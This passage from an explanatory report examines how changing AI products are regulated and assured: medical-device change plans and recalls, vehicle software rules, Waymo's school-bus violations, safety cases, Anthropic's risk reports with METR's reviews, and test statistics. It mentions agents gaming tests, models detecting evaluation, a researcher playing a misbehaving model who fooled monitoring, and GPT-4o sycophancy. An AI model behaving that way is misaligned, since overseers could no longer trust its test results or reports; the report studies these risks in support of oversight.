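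Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and could not identify what holds makers back. Makers of the other devices may leave the models locked, make changes too small to need a submission, or file a new submission for each change, so these devices do not necessarily change without supervision.

The public can't always see what a plan allows. Dabek and colleagues looked for four elements and found that all four were public for 72% of the plans: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the maker will notify users. A hospital that buys one of the other devices may not know how the software could change or how the hospital would find out.

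Recalls give some indication of how AI devices perform after release. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, had 182 recalls between them, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation (results summarised in American Hospital Association, *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). In a similar study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, typically 1.2 years after authorisation.

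Problems that appear so early suggest that there was too little testing before release. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale and often needs no new trial on patients. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the makers of almost a quarter of the 903 devices said they had done no clinical performance study. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had more recalls per device, and larger ones. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also links missing clinical evidence to a higher risk of recall.

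These findings are only correlations. Lee and colleagues found that devices from publicly traded companies were also more likely to be recalled, which might reflect wider use or closer scrutiny as much as worse products. Recall figures also omit faults that nobody noticed, including the gradual drift that worried Babic and colleagues. None of these studies compares devices with and without change plans, so there is no good evidence yet that the plans make patients safer.

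Direct checks in hospitals are less common, and their results can be worrying. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested the Michigan hospital's sepsis model on records of about 38,000 past admissions there. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, and it ranked patients by risk far less accurately than its developer had reported. The FDA had not reviewed this model, so the result is only weak evidence about authorised devices, but it shows how misleading a developer's figures can be when a hospital has different patients.

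### What the FDA and the UK regulator have changed

The FDA has kept the change plan and now focuses more on devices in use. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on the whole life of an AI device. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, this guidance includes monitoring plans to detect data drift. The current edition of the FDA's advice on change plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), appeared that August and keeps the same three parts. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how it should measure the performance of AI devices in everyday practice. By asking, it acknowledged the gap Chakraborty criticizes, which is that its guidance does not specify how to quantify safety over time.

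*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports that the FDA also denied a petition for an exemption from 510(k) review for software that helps radiologists detect disease, and reaffirmed change plans as its preferred way to handle later modifications.

The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), agreed with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023 on five principles for change plans. Since 16 June 2025, manufacturers selling devices in Great Britain have had stricter duties to collect evidence from use and report serious incidents. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and officials try out ways of testing new AI devices before the rules are settled. In September 2025 the agency set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for AI in healthcare.

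### UN rules for vehicle software

Many countries, including EU members and Japan, approve each type of vehicle before sale under rules agreed at the United Nations. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates. It requires an authority to check the manufacturer's process for managing updates, and the certificate the manufacturer receives lasts up to three years.

Before each update, the manufacturer must work out whether the update affects any system that an authority has approved, such as the brakes or steering. If it would change an approved characteristic, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing it. The manufacturer can release other updates but must keep a record of them. If an installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or to a safe state.

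The regulation gives approved software an identification number that an inspector can read from the car to check whether the installed version matches the approved one. Customers of the nine AI companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined had no comparable way to check which model was answering them.

Self-driving systems need more than this, because no test track can reproduce every situation on a public road. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft general regulation on automated driving and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote that June. Regulations adopted at a June session normally enter into force early the following year.

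The draft combines several kinds of evidence. An authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning how it identifies hazards, makes decisions and controls changes. The manufacturer supplies a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. Authorities check parts of that argument with tests on tracks and roads. The manufacturer must then monitor its vehicles in service and report serious events, so new evidence after release can reopen the safety case.

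### Waymo and the school buses

The US has no approval of this kind. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigates defects later. A repair counts as a recall even if the company makes it by remote update.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, operates driverless taxis in several American cities. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, the federal agency opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo taxi driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times that Waymo's taxis had illegally passed its buses since the start of the school year.

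Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, after it had installed the corrected software in all of them. Fixing a mechanical fault would usually take much longer. But the Austin district said that at least five of the violations happened after Waymo told it about earlier updates meant to solve the problem. The district reported more violations after the recall, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

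Regulators usually judge a recall by how many products the company has repaired. Waymo's recall was complete by that measure before it was announced, yet its taxis continued to pass buses. For software, the better test is whether the dangerous behaviour has stopped. The Austin district could check this without relying on Waymo because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles.

### Are Waymo's taxis safer than human drivers?

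In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared crashes per mile for driverless vehicles and human drivers. The driverless vehicles covered 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025, and the human crash rates were for similar roads in the same cities. They counted all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

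Waymo's taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. Waymo later reported about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury over 127 million miles driven up to September 2025.

The human rates are harder to establish because many minor crashes between human drivers never reach the police, whereas Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal agency. The researchers adjusted for this and for where the taxis drive, but both adjustments involve judgement. Underreporting affects serious injuries less, because people rarely fail to report them. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison at this mileage. The differences are large enough that the taxis still probably injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same streets.

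The comparison is less informative about any one version of the software because it combines miles driven with many successive versions. A recent update could have made one situation more dangerous without much effect on the total. The crash rate also leaves out school bus violations that don't cause a crash. If a taxi passes a stopped bus when no child is crossing, those miles still count as crash-free. Waymo's vehicles could therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a serious fault that needed correcting.

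### What carries over to chatbots and agents

Several of these methods would work for the example toy. Its provider could write a change plan for the toy's speech recognition that allows monthly retraining and requires testing each version on recordings of children in each age group. The provider would withhold any update that exceeded the original's number of misheard sentences by more than a set margin. It could also give each version a number that parents and inspectors can read, as carmakers do, and report serious incidents to regulators.

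Speech recognition suits a change plan because it is a narrow task, unlike the toy's conversation. Fibresolve can give only two answers, whereas an update could alter the toy's replies in ways that no plan had listed. As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The longest experience with change plans therefore comes from systems much simpler than a chatbot.

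Chatbots also lack an agreed measure of success. Surgeons had taken lung tissue from 95% of the patients in the Fibresolve study, so the researchers could check almost every answer against strong evidence of the true diagnosis. A crash is also easy to recognise. Nobody has such a test for whether a chatbot's bedtime story was too frightening, and two sensible parents might disagree. Even where a test exists, an agent may learn to pass it without doing the task properly, as the agents in Vaid's experiments did.

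The other large difference is how much the provider controls the setting. Waymo chooses the cities and roads where its taxis operate, and can keep them off a road they handle badly. Fibresolve's answers go to specialists who can overrule them. The toy talks with a child, who may be alone, about whatever the child brings up. A general-purpose agent may work with websites and tools its provider has never seen. A provider can recover some control by restricting the product. A toy that only told stories from a reviewed collection would be duller, but its provider could test it much as a medical device is tested.

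Both fields also rely on companies controlling their own updates. Imvaria decides when to replace its model, and Waymo can change every taxi in its fleet. The toy company rents its language model, so it could follow a change plan only if its supplier cooperated.

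## What would a case that an AI product is safe look like?

The example toy's conversations are too open-ended for a change plan like the one for Imvaria's lung software. The toy company could still write down why it believes the toy is safe, with its evidence, so that others can check the reasoning. Engineers call this a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

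The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. Offshore oil companies and railways followed after fatal accidents in the late 1980s, and owners of high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Regulators in each industry had relied on detailed rules. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal and the company has to show how it meets that goal.

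EU product law still works mainly through lists of requirements. In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) found no structured argument in the Machinery Regulation or the AI Act that a product is safe if it meets their requirements. This hardly matters for an air fryer, because decades of experience connect the standards to fewer fires, but nobody has comparable experience with talking toys. Wolny and colleagues also found that safety cases are well established in carmaking but rare among makers of machinery.

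### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the toy does not encourage children to eat wild berries". Evidence consists of established facts, such as test results or accident records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and authors sometimes leave it out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template in which evidence sits directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. A test report can show that the system failed at certain tasks, but readers also need a reason to think that those tasks resemble the attacks.

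A safety case includes its assumptions, which are the conditions under which the argument holds. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail, for example that all the testers spoke like adults. The author should look for defeaters and either answer them or record them as remaining doubts.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds two rules. The top claim must concern an outcome, so "we followed the standard" or "we used the best available tests" is not enough. The reader should also presume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Product law generally presumes the opposite once goods are on sale, since the authority then has to find the danger.

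### A short case for the example toy

The case below covers only dangerous advice from the toy. Its top claim is that the toy's advice will seriously injure fewer than one child a year across all 100,000 toys. It assumes that the users are between three and eight, that each toy has 20 conversations a day, and that the toy has no tools. The numbers are invented. A full case would also cover frightening stories, privacy and the battery.

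| Claim | Evidence | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model composes dangerous advice in at most 1 conversation in 100,000 | Hazard test: children's questions about fire, medicines, plants and water. Long-talk test: conversations lasting an hour | Real children ask things that no tester thought of |
| 2. The filter stops at least 99% of that advice | Filter test: dangerous replies, some written by people and some produced by the model | The filter misses the same replies that the model gets wrong |
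| 3. **Weak link:** at most 1% of the dangerous replies that children hear lead to a serious injury | Estimates from child psychologists, and accident records | Young children may trust a favourite toy more than the psychologists expect |
| 4. A toy's memory does not make claims 1 and 2 false | Old-toy test: the first three tests repeated with six months of stored memories | Invented memories may differ from real ones |

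These claims support the top claim by multiplication. The toys have 730 million conversations a year. By claim 1, the model writes dangerous advice in at most 7,300 of them, and by claim 2, at most 73 of those replies reach a child. By claim 3, these cause at most 0.73 serious injuries a year.

Claim 3 has the weakest support because no responsible company would give children dangerous advice to see how many follow it. If the true figure were 10%, the expected number of injuries would rise to 7.3 a year and the top claim would be false. More testing of the model would not establish the true figure, but the company could rely less on claim 3, for example by having the toy refer every question about eating, medicine or fire to a parent. The multiplication also assumes that the model and the filter fail independently. If a playground nickname for a dangerous stunt confuses the model, it may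 well confuse the filter too, and then the filter would stop far fewer than 99% of the dangerous replies.

The company also needs a rule for updates. A simple one is that an update reopens every claim whose evidence came from something the update changes. A new model reopens claims 1, 2 and 4, because it may make mistakes that the filter has never processed. The company would repeat all four tests and withhold the update if any result fell outside its limit. A new filter reopens claims 2 and 4. A serious injury reopens the whole case, and so does a new tool or purpose, which may bring hazards that none of the claims cover.

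### Four lines of argument

Most safety cases for AI use some mix of four arguments, which are that the system cannot cause the harm, that safeguards prevent it, that the system will not cause it, and that the setting contains it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls the first three inability, control and trustworthiness arguments.

An inability argument is the simplest. The example toy cannot spend the family's money, however strangely the model behaves, because it has no connection to a payment service. The argument fails as soon as the company adds such a connection. With language models it also weakens as the models improve. In 2024 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, considered capability tests sufficient for some severe risks, such as humans irreversibly losing control of AI, because models then lacked the necessary skills. But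 once models reach the top of a test, it can no longer establish what they are unable to do. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the best task-based tests of research ability at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had saturated in this way by that month.

Safeguards fail when someone gets around them or when they stop working unnoticed. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had a researcher work inside Anthropic for several weeks and play the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR still thinks current models would find this very hard, because monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the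 researcher's notes. This argument holds only if the company can read a model's reasoning and that reasoning accurately reflects what the model is doing.

The third argument, that the system will not do the harm, relies on how it behaves in tests. The argument fails if the model behaves differently in use, and some models can detect when they are being tested. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and broadly agreed with it, but warned that the model's awareness of being tested may have weakened the results. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught.

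One argument for safety is that other people or physical limits in the product's setting can contain the harm. Specialists can overrule Fibresolve, Waymo chooses which roads its cars drive on, and a parent in the room can step in while a child plays with the toy. This argument can fail even if the software stays the same, as when the child takes the toy to bed.

The toy's case uses three of the four. Claim 1 is about what the model will not do, claim 2 is about a safeguard, and claim 3 relies largely on the child's setting. Barrett and colleagues also mention deference arguments, in which people rely on the judgement of a trusted AI system. Anthropic's August report contains an early step in that direction, Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Such a review may find errors, but it adds little assurance without separate evidence that Claude's judgement on the subject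 is sound.

### From frontier models to whole products

Much of the later work on AI safety cases builds on a paper by Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper covers catastrophic risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Several developers already had safety frameworks, which are company policies that call for extra precautions when a model reaches a certain level of capability. A safety case must also justify the policy by explaining why a model below that level is safe enough.

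One illustrative safety case concerns a model that anyone with a free account can use. It treats the risk as unacceptable if, in any year, the model has at least a one in ten million chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The case argues that the model is unable to cause such an event. Experts identify the capabilities that would make the event possible, and tests establish that the model lacks them. The case allows for a year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software, and for further training with up to 10% of the computing power used originally. The developer must write a new case if either limit is exceeded.

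The limits make it unusually clear when the case expires, though they would miss most fine-tuning, as the EU's computing threshold does. The one-in-ten-million target is more doubtful, because capability tests cannot measure the yearly probability of an event that has never happened. The figure would therefore rest on expert judgement. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be enough even for near-future models.

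Habli and colleagues, at the University of York, object that such cases examine a model in isolation from the places where people use it. Their alternative is the BIG argument, short for balanced, integrated and grounded. It weighs safety against other values, connects the technical evidence with the social setting, and keeps to established safety practice. It has four parts, which fit the example toy well:

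- The ethics argument would deal with trade-offs. Recording every conversation would help the company find dangerous replies, but it would also put children's secrets on a server.
- The system argument would cover the toy as a whole, including the microphone, the filter and the parents.
- One model argument would cover the speech recogniser, which has a single purpose and which the company can test against recordings.
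- Another would cover the general-purpose language model, using tests of its capabilities and attempts to break its safeguards.

The BIG argument is the better starting point for a consumer product. Even if a supplier showed that its language model cannot help anyone build a weapon, the toy company would still not know whether its toy answers questions about berries safely. But the BIG argument takes more work, and a small company may have no one who can write all four parts.

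### Templates and live measurements

Templates could reduce that work. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of a safety case into three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence, then combines them into four reusable patterns. The researchers, from the Australian science agency CSIRO, apply their framework to an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts.

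One pattern for tasks with no agreed right answer is to argue that the AI system is no riskier than whatever people used before. A contracts office, for example, could compare the system with its own staff. But nobody ever certified the staff as safe, so the new system may only match an unexamined standard. A toy company would struggle to choose a comparison, because a talking toy might replace a picture book, a television programme or a conversation with a parent.

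Lee and colleagues also describe a pattern for systems that keep changing. It draws on earlier work on dynamic safety cases, which link claims to live measurements. When a measurement crosses a limit, the claims that depend on it are flagged, and someone must gather new evidence or withdraw the product.

For the toy, the company might track the proportion of conversations with children under six. Suppose the psychologists behind claim 3 assumed that it was 40%. If it reached 60%, the company would reopen the claim, since younger children may be more likely to do what a toy tells them. The company could also reopen claims 1, 2 and 4 if an hourly check like the one Chauvin and colleagues used suggested that the supplier had replaced the model.

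Live measurements show when evidence is out of date, but they cannot fix a flawed argument. They also work only for claims that can be measured. The company can automatically count the replies its filter blocks but not the ones it misses, so a fall in blocked replies could mean either that the model is safer or that the filter is worse.

### How confident can anyone be in the top claim?

A reader of a safety case needs to know both its claim and how much confidence that claim deserves, because a company can raise its confidence by claiming less. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun tomorrow and whose similar forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20. The prediction of sun is like the claim that the toy will injure fewer than one child a year. Confidence is the probability that the safety case adequately supports that claim.

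Barrett and colleagues applied an existing method called Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, and the conclusion needed all of them to be true. If doubts about the components are independent, the confidence in each multiplies:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the reader must be about 99.3% confident in each of the seven components. Adding up the doubts gives nearly the same answer, because seven doubts of 0.7% come to 4.9%. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the conclusion would be only 70%. A complete safety case has many more than seven components.

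The toy company can use the same calculation to decide which claims to strengthen. Suppose it is 95% confident in claims 1, 2 and 4 but only 60% confident in claim 3. Its confidence in the top claim is then about 51%. Raising the three stronger claims to 99% would bring this to 58%, while raising claim 3 to 95% would bring it to 81%.

Barrett and colleagues found it hard to justify the individual numbers, particularly for claims about the future. They tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and revise, but they used language models instead of experts. This makes the process easier to repeat and inspect, but repeatable estimates can be consistently wrong, especially if the models share the same blind spots. Frontier AI also has no standards like those for cars and aircraft, which specify how much rigour each level of danger requires.

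The multiplication can also be too pessimistic. If two unrelated arguments support the same claim and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. But truly unrelated arguments are rare. One popular method breaks down the claim that a system is sufficiently safe into claims that its data and its trained model are each "sufficient". Wolny and colleagues point out that how good the data must be depends on the model, so nobody can judge the two separately. The percentages are most useful for comparing parts of a case, and a regulator should be wary of a company that offers one as proof.

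### Anthropic's risk reports and their reviewers

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is probably the closest thing to a published safety case from a leading AI developer. It runs to 186 pages, and the company issues a new edition every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The report covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model with wide access inside an organisation tampering with that organisation's systems or decisions.

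The argument about this risk is structured as a safety case, with eight numbered claims, some of which have sub-claims. The third, for example, is that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The support for it comes from experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way the company trained the current models, and tests of those models. The first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, matters most, because a lack of observed misconduct is reassuring only if a model could not have hidden it. Anthropic acknowledges in a section on limitations that this claim could be wrong, since models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes.

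The report is weaker on objectives because its claims use terms such as "low" and "somewhat likely", which two readers may interpret differently. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and later attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. A safety case should change with new evidence in this way, but without numbers it is difficult to tell how large the change was or what would justify another.

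The report also goes out of date quickly. It appeared on 14 August and covered events up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz wrote that this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. He also noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, could have requested an outside review but had not.

METR has reviewed parts of these reports, and its review of the previous edition, from February, illustrates why a safety case needs sound evidence even when its conclusion is correct. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that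 Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Anthropic was therefore right about the risk, but its report had not shown this. If a similar survey had supported a false conclusion, readers could not have detected the error from the report. The scope was also narrow. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that neither the report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview.

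The August edition had two reviews. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised METR's verdict as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low. For the second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up its research. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is serious because an early warning is of little use if the company recognises it months late.

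### Objections to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The standard example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for more than 30 years.

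The usual reply is to have someone else attack the case. Barrett and colleagues recommend challengers from outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws. AISI adds that a failed attack counts as evidence only if the attackers were capable and had a good reason to succeed. This answers much of the objection if the challengers start early. If the toy is already in the shops, both the company and the challengers it pays will find it awkward to conclude that claim 3 lacks proper support.

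Another objection is that writing the case takes the place of making the product safe. Feakins and colleagues, who support safety cases, think current work on frontier AI risks this. In their account, developers of frontier AI argue that a finished model is safe because tests found no serious fault. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, rely on careful decisions throughout an engine's design, and testing is only one step. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case organises the collection of evidence from the start of development until the product's retirement.

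That reply describes good practice, but no one has established how common it is. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries have adopted safety cases because the idea seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but people who write them for a living are not the best judges. Wolny and colleagues note that many methods in safety engineering lack the same evidence because experiments would be slow and expensive. The February risk report offers some support for the method. METR could identify the faulty survey because Anthropic had stated what the survey was meant to prove.

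The objection about reviewers is the hardest to answer. A reviewer has to understand the system well enough to judge the case, see the evidence and be free to reject the conclusion. Reviewers' access has improved but is still limited. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative, because it might help competitors. The public can read METR's conclusion but cannot check it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is socially too close to Anthropic's employees, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR's willingness to publish criticism suggests that it is not compliant, but Gyges is right about authority, since METR can say that a case is inadequate but cannot stop a release.

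A notified body has that power over products it must certify, but may lack the expertise. Wolny and colleagues doubt that following the available guidance guarantees that a notified body will accept a safety case for AI in a machine. For the example toy, the reviewer would also need evidence about the supplier's language model. The supplier could write its own safety case for the model and show it to the reviewer in confidence. If the supplier refused, the reviewer would have to judge claim 1 on the toy company's tests alone, and those tests would no longer be valid whenever the supplier changed the model.

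## How much testing is enough, and how long do the results hold?

The safety case for the example toy includes the claim that the language model composes dangerous advice in at most 1 in 100,000 conversations. Suppose the company holds 3,000 test conversations and finds no dangerous advice. That is far too few conversations to support the claim. A simple statistical rule gives the number that would be enough, but it works only if the tests resemble real use, the product stays the same afterwards, and the model behaves in tests as it does with children.

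### The rule of three

Suppose a fault occurs in a proportion *p* of conversations. The chance that one conversation is free of it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent conversations are all free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean test becomes. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean test, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

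(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If *n* independent, representative trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A product with a higher rate would pass all *n* trials less than one time in 20.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no catastrophic injuries to blood vessels. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial. This can make a side effect seem more common than it is, because 3/n is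 an upper limit, not an estimate.

After 3,000 clean test conversations, the toy's failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. With 2 million conversations a day, that would mean 2,000 bad conversations a day. To show that fewer than one a day goes wrong, the company would need about 6 million clean conversations. A hundred testers who each held 50 conversations a day would take more than three years. Customers have that many conversations with the toys in three days, so they would encounter a fault long before the testers could rule it out.

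These figures assume that the test finds no failures. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 9.5 million conversations instead of 6 million.

Splitting a claim into parts can reduce the amount of testing. The toy's safety case implies that dangerous advice reaches a child in at most 1 conversation in 10 million, and testing this directly would take 30 million clean conversations. Testing the model and the filter separately takes 300,000 clean conversations for the model and 300 dangerous replies for the filter, which must stop all of them. This approach assumes that the filter works as well on the model's real mistakes as on the 300 examples.

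### Limits on proving very low failure rates

Engineers met this problem in aircraft and railways long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect of a program that has run for some time without failing, if the observer knows nothing else about it. If it has run for *t₀* hours, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failure is:

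R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for another 1,000. Aviation rules call for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, which is about 115,000 years. Testing for that long would take more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once.

The observer can reach a stronger conclusion by starting with a stronger belief, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief rather than on the testing. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but is willing to test it for only a thousand. That observer has to more or less believe the conclusion before testing starts.

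*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) contains the best-known calculation for vehicles. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a manufacturer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, as the rule of three gives. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. If some deaths occurred and the manufacturer wanted to estimate the rate to within 20%, it would need about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

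By the same arithmetic, common harms require much less testing. Drivers report about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so roughly 4 million injury-free miles would show that a vehicle matches that rate. This is why Waymo's record of 127 million miles supports a firm conclusion about injuries but not about deaths. Similarly, a toy company can use a few thousand sentences to measure how often its toy mishears a child, but no affordable test can directly establish that the toy will seriously injure fewer than one child a year.

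### When the tests differ from real use

The rule of three assumes that the company draws its test conversations at random from the ones children will have. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) stress that this is demanding, because the tester needs an accurate picture of how people use the product, has to sample from it properly, and needs a reliable way to judge each result. If an automatic grader catches only half of the dangerous replies, a clean test of 3,000 conversations puts the upper limit on the rate of dangerous replies at 2 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

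The test conversations also need to be independent. If the 3,000 conversations are 30 variations on each of 100 scripts, the company may learn little more than it would from 100 conversations, and the limit would then be nearer 3%. Littlewood and Strigini add that a product's reliability depends on the setting in which it is used, and that engineers had no method for converting a result from one setting to another. A test with adults who speak clearly and change the subject politely therefore gives no limit for four-year-olds.

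People who search for failures depart furthest from random sampling. Suppose a question produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks it once will almost certainly see a safe answer, but one who asks it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 313 harmful requests and five small models trained to refuse them. When Llama 3.1 8B gave a single answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

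These models are much smaller than the leading ones, so the percentages do not apply to the leading models. However, anyone can use the same method on those models, because asking again takes no technical skill. For a risk that depends on misuse, a company should therefore report how much effort it takes to produce a failure, as well as how often ordinary users encounter one.

### What survives an update

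An update can invalidate earlier test results because the rule of three applies only to a system that doesn't change. Twelve monthly tests of 3,000 failure-free conversations count as one test of 36,000 only if all twelve versions have the same failure rate. Repairs can also invalidate earlier results. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. In some large systems, fixes eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

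Reliability researchers have several ways to keep part of the old evidence. One is to treat earlier versions as a sample of what the developer produces. If all *n* earlier products met the requirement, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the probability that the next one will too is:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After 11 harmless monthly updates, the probability that the twelfth is also harmless would be 12/13, or about 92%. This estimate assumes that every update has the same chance of being harmless, independently of the others. Littlewood and Strigini thought such assumptions were probably optimistic even for conventional software. An update that changes the training method, as OpenAI's did when it made GPT-4o sycophantic, can hardly be assumed to have the same chance of being harmless as 11 routine ones.

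Engineers can change a product in small steps and test only the part they changed, but retraining a language model may alter behaviour well beyond the intended change.

A third method combines testing with an examination of the design. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if inspection has made engineers 95% confident that a system contains no relevant faults, a period of clean operation supports a prediction of clean operation for about ten times as long. The toy company could use this method for the code that switches the toy off at bedtime, which a programmer can read line by line, but not for the language model, because nobody can inspect a model closely enough to reach that level of confidence.

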